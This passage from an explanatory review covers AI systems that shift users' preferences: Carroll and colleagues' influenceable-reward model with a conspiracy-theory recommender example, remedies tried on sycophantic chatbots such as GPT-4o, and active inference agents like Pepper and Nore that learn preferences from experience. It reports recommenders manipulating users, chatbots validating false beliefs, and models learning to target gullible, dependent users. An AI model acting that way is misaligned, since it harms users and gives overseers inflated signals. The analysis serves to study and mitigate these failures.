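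When a system changes what someone wants, it is no longer clear which preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Each action can change both the world and θ, which stands for everything that affects how the person judges outcomes, including beliefs and moods. The system still adds up rewards, but someone has to decide which θ to use when calculating each one.

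In one of their examples, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later does nothing, he returns to his original state. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist. For simplicity, suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0 and the app has three chances to act.

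| Preferences that count | First showing | Second showing | Third showing | Total | Best choice for the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before influence | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | Do nothing |
| During influence | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Show them |
| After influence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | Show them |

Judging the app by the preferences Bob has at each moment rewards it for making him easier to please, even though this may seem the most respectful choice. A recommender that maximises clicks over time uses roughly this standard. Judging the app by his final preferences is worse, because the app can then do anything to him as long as he ends up approving.

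Relying on Bob's original preferences gives the right answer here only because the app measured them early enough. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the app first measured his preferences, it would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to lose interest. The same rule could make a therapy chatbot encourage harmful ways of thinking because the user endorsed them at the start.

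Serving people's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original preferences would make him a poet and encourage him to remain one.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. The table could be the same if the app offered piano lessons that someone dreaded at first and later loved, but many people would want the app to offer those lessons. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might welcome a change that comes from learning but object to one that comes from manipulation. This distinction could separate the piano lessons from the conspiracy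 theories, although a system could influence those preferences about change too.

Planning less far ahead helps only in some cases. If the app could act only once and judged each showing by Bob's preferences at that moment, it would gain nothing from converting him. But an app that plans less far ahead has more reason to use clickbait, which gets a click now but lowers the reader's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Under this rule, the system in Bob's case has to do nothing.

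### Remedies tried on real users

The simplest remedy is to give user feedback less weight. In Meta's experiment, reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes and cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%. The share of answers containing "bye" was still almost three times the original level. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

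OpenAI changed its release process on a live product, without a controlled comparison. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and that outside researchers found it better at recognising mental health problems. Because GPT-5 was a new model, the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. Some users complained that it was colder, and in October an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

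Developers can also use slower signals, such as whether a person returns the next day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, a next-day return is better evidence of value than a longer session. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o also did well on daily returns, so tracking them would not have revealed the problem. Slow signals are also harder to use in training, because it is difficult to predict from a single answer whether someone will still be using a chatbot weeks later.

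Asking people later would catch some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages the assistant had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most of the users who had acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed still held those beliefs, so they would probably have given it a good review.

Random variation can at least measure a system's influence. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. On a smaller scale, Joachims and colleagues reordered search results to separate the effect of position from that of quality. Neither study tested whether constant small variations would keep a recommender's estimates accurate over many months.

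### Remedies not yet tried on real users

In theory, a little random exploration would work well in the news app. Suppose the app reserves 20 of its 100 places for randomly chosen stories, split evenly between sport and science, and fills the other 80 according to the previous day's clicks. Sport then settles at about 58 places instead of continuing to climb, and the reader always sees at least ten science stories. The drawback is that someone who really dislikes science also sees ten a day.

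Another proposal, from Carroll and other researchers in 2022, is to penalise a recommender for shifting people's preferences. Bob's case shows how hard it is to set the penalty. Over three showings, converting him gains the app 100 points, so a single penalty of 150 would prevent it. Over 30 showings, converting him gains 2,800 points, and the same penalty would make no difference. A penalty for each showing after his conversion would have to be at least 100 to work for any number of showings, and it would also rule out the piano lessons. The app would also need to estimate what Bob would have come to want without it, since people's preferences change for other reasons, such as age and circumstances.

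Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead of a penalty. At each step, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have when using the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. One limit applies to the gap at any moment, and the other to the sum of the gaps over time. For example, if interest in sport is measured from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.02 every day would reach a total limit of 0.5 in 25 days.

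The first limit is meant to control the speed of change, but the formula restricts only the distance from the baseline, so a system could move the full permitted distance in one step. The method also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes might show no gap from the baseline. The paper leaves open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use, though it suggests that for a teaching assistant, a human tutor might be a better baseline than no help.

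Users could also protect themselves by consuming less. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) found in a mathematical model that users who know that a recommender influences them could limit unwanted changes in their opinions this way, while still getting some benefit from the recommender. But users have to notice the influence and be able to cut down, which would be hardest for people like the gullible and dependent users that Williams and colleagues' model learned to target.

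## Agents that learn preferences of their own

A robot alone in an empty building has no user to observe. If its designers give it no reward function either, it has no goal under standard reinforcement learning. Some researchers think such an agent can still acquire preferences from its own experience. Much of their work uses active inference, which Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) describe in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* as a single principle behind perception, action, planning, decision-making and learning in living things or machines.

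An active inference agent has two sets of beliefs about the future. The first predicts what would happen under each plan it could follow. The second, its preferences, describes the outcomes it expects to bring about whichever plan it chooses. These preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes or states of the world, with higher probabilities for what the agent prefers more. The agent looks for a plan whose predicted results match its preferences.

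The second set works as a target rather than a forecast, even though its preferences are called beliefs. An agent can therefore give a high preference probability to an outcome it predicts it will probably miss, just as someone can want to win the lottery without expecting to.

### Preference satisfaction and information gain

The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, *G*, and lower is better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, show that it has two parts:

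*G*(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

The expected log preference is the average of log P(*o*) over the outcomes *o* that the plan might produce, where P(*o*) is the preference probability of *o*. The expected information gain is how much those outcomes would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world. A plan can therefore be attractive because it leads to outcomes the agent prefers, because the agent would learn something, or both.

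Most of the experiments use FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice that contains holes and a goal. Suppose the agent has no preferences yet, so ice, hole and goal each have a probability of 1/3. It can step onto a tile that it knows is ice, or onto an unknown tile that is equally likely to be a hole or the goal. The agent would learn nothing from stepping onto the ice, so the expected free energy is just the preference term, −log(1/3), or 1.10. The unknown tile has the same preference term, but stepping onto it also has an expected information gain of log 2, or 0.69, which reduces the expected free energy to 0.41.

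In Sajid and colleagues' version, the probability that the agent chooses a plan rises exponentially as *G* falls, much as in the Boltzmann choice model. Under the simplest form of this rule, the agent in this example would try the unknown tile two-thirds of the time.

Curiosity alone doesn't motivate an agent for long. Sajid and colleagues tested an agent that had no preferences and could not learn any. It reached the goal about half the time and fell into the hole the other half, because finding either one revealed where the other was. In a lake that never changed, the agent soon had little left to learn and stopped acting purposefully.

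When the researchers instead derived the preferences from an ordinary reward function, active inference behaved almost exactly like a form of reinforcement learning that tracks uncertainty. With a reward for the goal and a penalty for the hole, the two scored 99.5 and 99.8 out of 100. An agent that has to find its own preferences is a more distinctive case.

### How experience sets the preference

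In the simplest method, the agent starts with a count of 1 for every outcome, adds 1 each time it experiences that outcome, and divides each count by the total.

| | Ice | Hole | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| New count | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean preference | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of preferences. Adding 1 for each visit updates this distribution according to Bayes's rule.

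Because the agent has come to prefer ice, the expected free energy of the known ice falls to 0.62, while that of the unknown tile rises to 0.83. The agent now tries the unknown tile only 45% of the time, although the possible gain in information hasn't changed.

Pepper, a system described below, draws a random sample from the Dirichlet distribution instead of using its mean. This keeps the agent's behaviour varied while it has little experience. With counts of 7 for ice and 4 for holes, about 17% of samples rank holes above ice, so the agent sometimes acts on the opposite preference. After ten times as many visits in the same proportions, only about one sample in a thousand would rank holes above ice.

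Large counts also make a preference hard to change. After the ten visits in the table, five more visits to the goal would bring its count level with that of ice. After 100 visits in the same proportions, it would take 50. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that beliefs learned by this kind of counting become entrenched unless the agent also forgets, for example by letting old counts decay.

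Counting can also reinforce itself, as in the news app that showed more sport each time its reader clicked on sport. Suppose an agent can freely choose between a hole and a goal, starts with a count of 1 for each, and chooses each with a probability equal to its mean preference. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The agent's choices eventually settle into a stable mix, but every mix is equally likely. A few early steps can therefore lead two identical agents on identical lakes to develop opposite preferences.

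### Agents that came to seek holes

Sajid and colleagues observed something similar on a lake of nine tiles, with one hole and one goal, where the agent could pick up a Frisbee. They removed all preferences and first let the agent learn only about the lake. It explored efficiently, without revisiting tiles, and kept finding new routes in later episodes.

The researchers then let the agent learn preferences instead. In some trials, it fell into the hole first and couldn't leave, so it kept observing itself there and came to prefer holes. In other trials, it kept ending up with the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When an agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

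The agent learned to prefer safe ice for the first three time steps and its usual destination after that, so it had acquired a preference for a whole sequence of events.

Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success, though anyone who wanted the Frisbee would call it a failure. Their reason is that the agent settled into a consistent way of behaving, which they see as learning what kind of creature it is.

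Almost any agent whose behavior settles down will meet this standard. Sajid and colleagues also say that an agent's ultimate goal is to persist over time, but the hole-seeker persists only because the simulation puts it back at the start of the lake for each new episode. A real robot that learned to prefer holes might be unable to continue after falling into one.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) uses a tougher standard, survival. Its simulated agents have bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and one version shifts its preferences towards relieving a particular need. In the original test environments, this improved survival where the unmodified agent struggled but reduced it where that agent already coped. In additional environments, it improved survival on average. An agent that concentrates on one need also experiences a narrower range of bodily states, so its beliefs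 about the others change little.

### Pepper, step by step

Researchers can list every outcome by hand in an environment as small as a nine-tile lake. In 2021, Sajid and other researchers built Pepper, which instead learns its own description of the environment before it learns any preferences.

1. **Learn a world model.** The agent explores and learns to predict what it will see after each action. It also learns to sort what it sees into categories of state. It goes where several copies of part of its model disagree, because disagreement suggests that there is something to learn.
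2. **Start with equal preferences.** The researchers freeze the world model, and every state begins with the same count.
3. **Act for an episode.** The agent uses the model to imagine the results of different plans, and follows the one with the lowest expected free energy.
4. **Update the counts.** The states it visited gain weight, whether or not they were good for anything.
5. **Act again.** The next episode uses the new preferences.

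Pepper is reward-free in that nothing outside the agent rewards it, but during the first step, disagreement within the model serves as an internal reward for exploring. The model stays frozen after that, so the researchers can attribute later changes in the agent's planning to its preferences.

The tests used FrozenLake and TileWorld, a simple three-dimensional environment. The agents developed confident preferences and acted to satisfy them when the environment stayed the same, but their preferences remained uncertain and they continued to explore when it kept changing. This is expected when preferences are learned by counting visits, because an agent that can't keep returning to the same place spreads its visits over many states and visits none of them much more than the others.

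However, an even spread of preferences can mean either that an agent has hardly any experience or that it has plenty and favours nothing. For example, counts of 2, 2 and 2 produce the same mean preferences as counts of 200, 200 and 200. Sampling distinguishes the two cases, because samples from the first agent will vary widely, while those from the second will all be close to even.

The FrozenLake tests measure exploration by comparing the agent's paths from different episodes. For every position on one path, the researchers find the distance to the nearest position on another path, and they record the largest of these distances. Agents that repeat the same route score low. *Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* compares Pepper with a newer system called Nore. In its tests, agents in a changing lake also started each episode from a different place. Their paths would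 have differed somewhat even if they had the same preferences as agents in a fixed lake, so the scores probably overstate how much their preferences encouraged exploration.

Nore does more than count its experiences. It mixes a random 30% of its real experiences with imagined ones, selects from these memories, and adjusts its preferences to keep them varied. In an unchanging lake, Pepper strengthened its preference for what it had experienced most, whereas Nore's preferences kept shifting until the last episode. Nore also explored more when the lake changed at intermediate rates. That isn't surprising for a method designed to keep preferences varied, but it shows how much the learning rule matters. Designers who let an agent learn its own preferences still choose how it forms them from experience.

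### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

Most active inference agents don't learn their preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four ways for a designer to set them. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a soft preference spreads it over several. Either kind can also be shaped, meaning it changes at every step and leads the agent through a series of intermediate goals.

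Ten agents of each type had 200 episodes to learn to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one. With hard, shaped preferences, all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success rates dropped sharply around the fiftieth episode but recovered quickly. At least 60% of these agents succeeded in most later episodes. The unshaped agents also learned more about the grid, and between them found all six routes to the goal.

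The unshaped agents sometimes favoured plans that they had rarely tried and that did not lead to the goal. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the way expected free energy compares predicted states with preferred ones. Suppose the preference gives the goal a probability of 0.98 and two other tiles 0.01 each. If the agent is 98% sure that a plan will put it on one of the wrong tiles, the mismatch is 4.45. If it has no idea where the plan leads and gives each tile 1/3, the mismatch is only 1.98. A familiar route to the goal passes through wrong tiles at every step except the last, so an unfamiliar plan can look better. A strong preference set by a designer can therefore push an agent towards the unfamiliar, which is the opposite of what counting usually does.

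Torresan and colleagues argue that setting a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function and raises the same difficulties. They leave to future research how agents could learn their preferences by counting.

### Learned preferences at larger scale

Active inference is no longer limited to small grids. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) applied it to much more complex tasks, where it needed about a tenth as much experience as strong reinforcement learning methods that don't use a world model. But some of the work with larger systems takes its preferences from existing reward functions, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) explains.

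Other systems learn preferences from experts. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) used 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert to learn which observation should come next in each of three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They contrast this with Sajid and colleagues' agents, which learned from their own experience.

*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest test, with 32 simulated robot tasks and two physical robots. For each simulated task, the agent used five expert demonstrations and its own successful attempts to learn to predict the states a successful run would pass through, and it treated those states as its preferences. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on 24 of the 32 tasks. One of the physical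 robots picked up blocks 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the best rival method, but the other reached its target only 34% of the time.

In all these robot tasks, a reward or a demonstration showed the agent what counted as success. The agent in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) has more freedom because it learns how to balance several objectives in different situations, but it learns this from an outer reward that measures progress towards a fixed goal. Researchers have tested learned preferences at a larger scale, but apparently not preferences that an agent forms by counting its own experiences without a reward.

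### Familiarity or preference

A critic could say that Pepper learns what is familiar rather than what it wants, because counting adds the same amount whether the agent chose an outcome, reached it by accident or could not avoid it. Someone who has taken the same crowded train for ten years may still hate it, but a counting agent in their place would come to prefer crowded trains.

Defenders can reply that a preference is whatever an agent acts to bring about. Sajid and colleagues treat preferences as a description of how the agent wishes to behave, and the agent can learn them from how often it meets each outcome. Psychologists have found that people, too, tend to like things more after seeing them often. They call this the mere-exposure effect, and the designers of Nore cite this research.

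Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) offer defenders a more general argument in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They show that any behaviour that satisfies certain physical assumptions about living things can be described as minimising risk (the mismatch between predicted and preferred states) and ambiguity. But a description that fits so much behaviour can't settle this dispute. It would fit a commuter who hates the train and one who enjoys it equally well, since both take it every morning.

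Critics might also call what Pepper learns a habit, which is easier to test. If someone blocks the usual route to the hole, an agent with only a habit will keep trying the same moves, while an agent that prefers the hole will look for another way in. Pepper and Sajid and colleagues' agents should pass this test, because their counts apply to outcomes or states and the agents plan their moves afresh.

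To separate familiarity from preference, researchers would have to control what the agent experiences. They could carry one agent to the hole 19 times and to the goal 9 times, and carry another to each 14 times. Once both agents knew the lake so well that neither destination offered any information, the researchers could let each agent choose between the hole and the goal from a point equally far from both. If all counts started at 1, the first agent would have counts of 20 for the hole and 10 for the goal, so it would go to the hole twice as often if it chose in proportion to its mean preferences. The second agent would have no preference between them.

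If either agent consistently chose the goal from the start, familiarity could not explain it. Counting can't produce that result, so the critics are right about where these preferences come from. Sajid and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because the agents' own moves determined all their visits.

Defenders could accept this and still call the result a preference, since the hole-seeking agent has a ranking of its own that steers its choices. But it is a very limited preference, because nothing that happens to the agent in the hole can count against going back. To learn to dislike a familiar outcome, the agent would need another standard for judging its experience. Hunger and thirst could provide one, as they do for the agents in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, but the researchers had to build those needs in.
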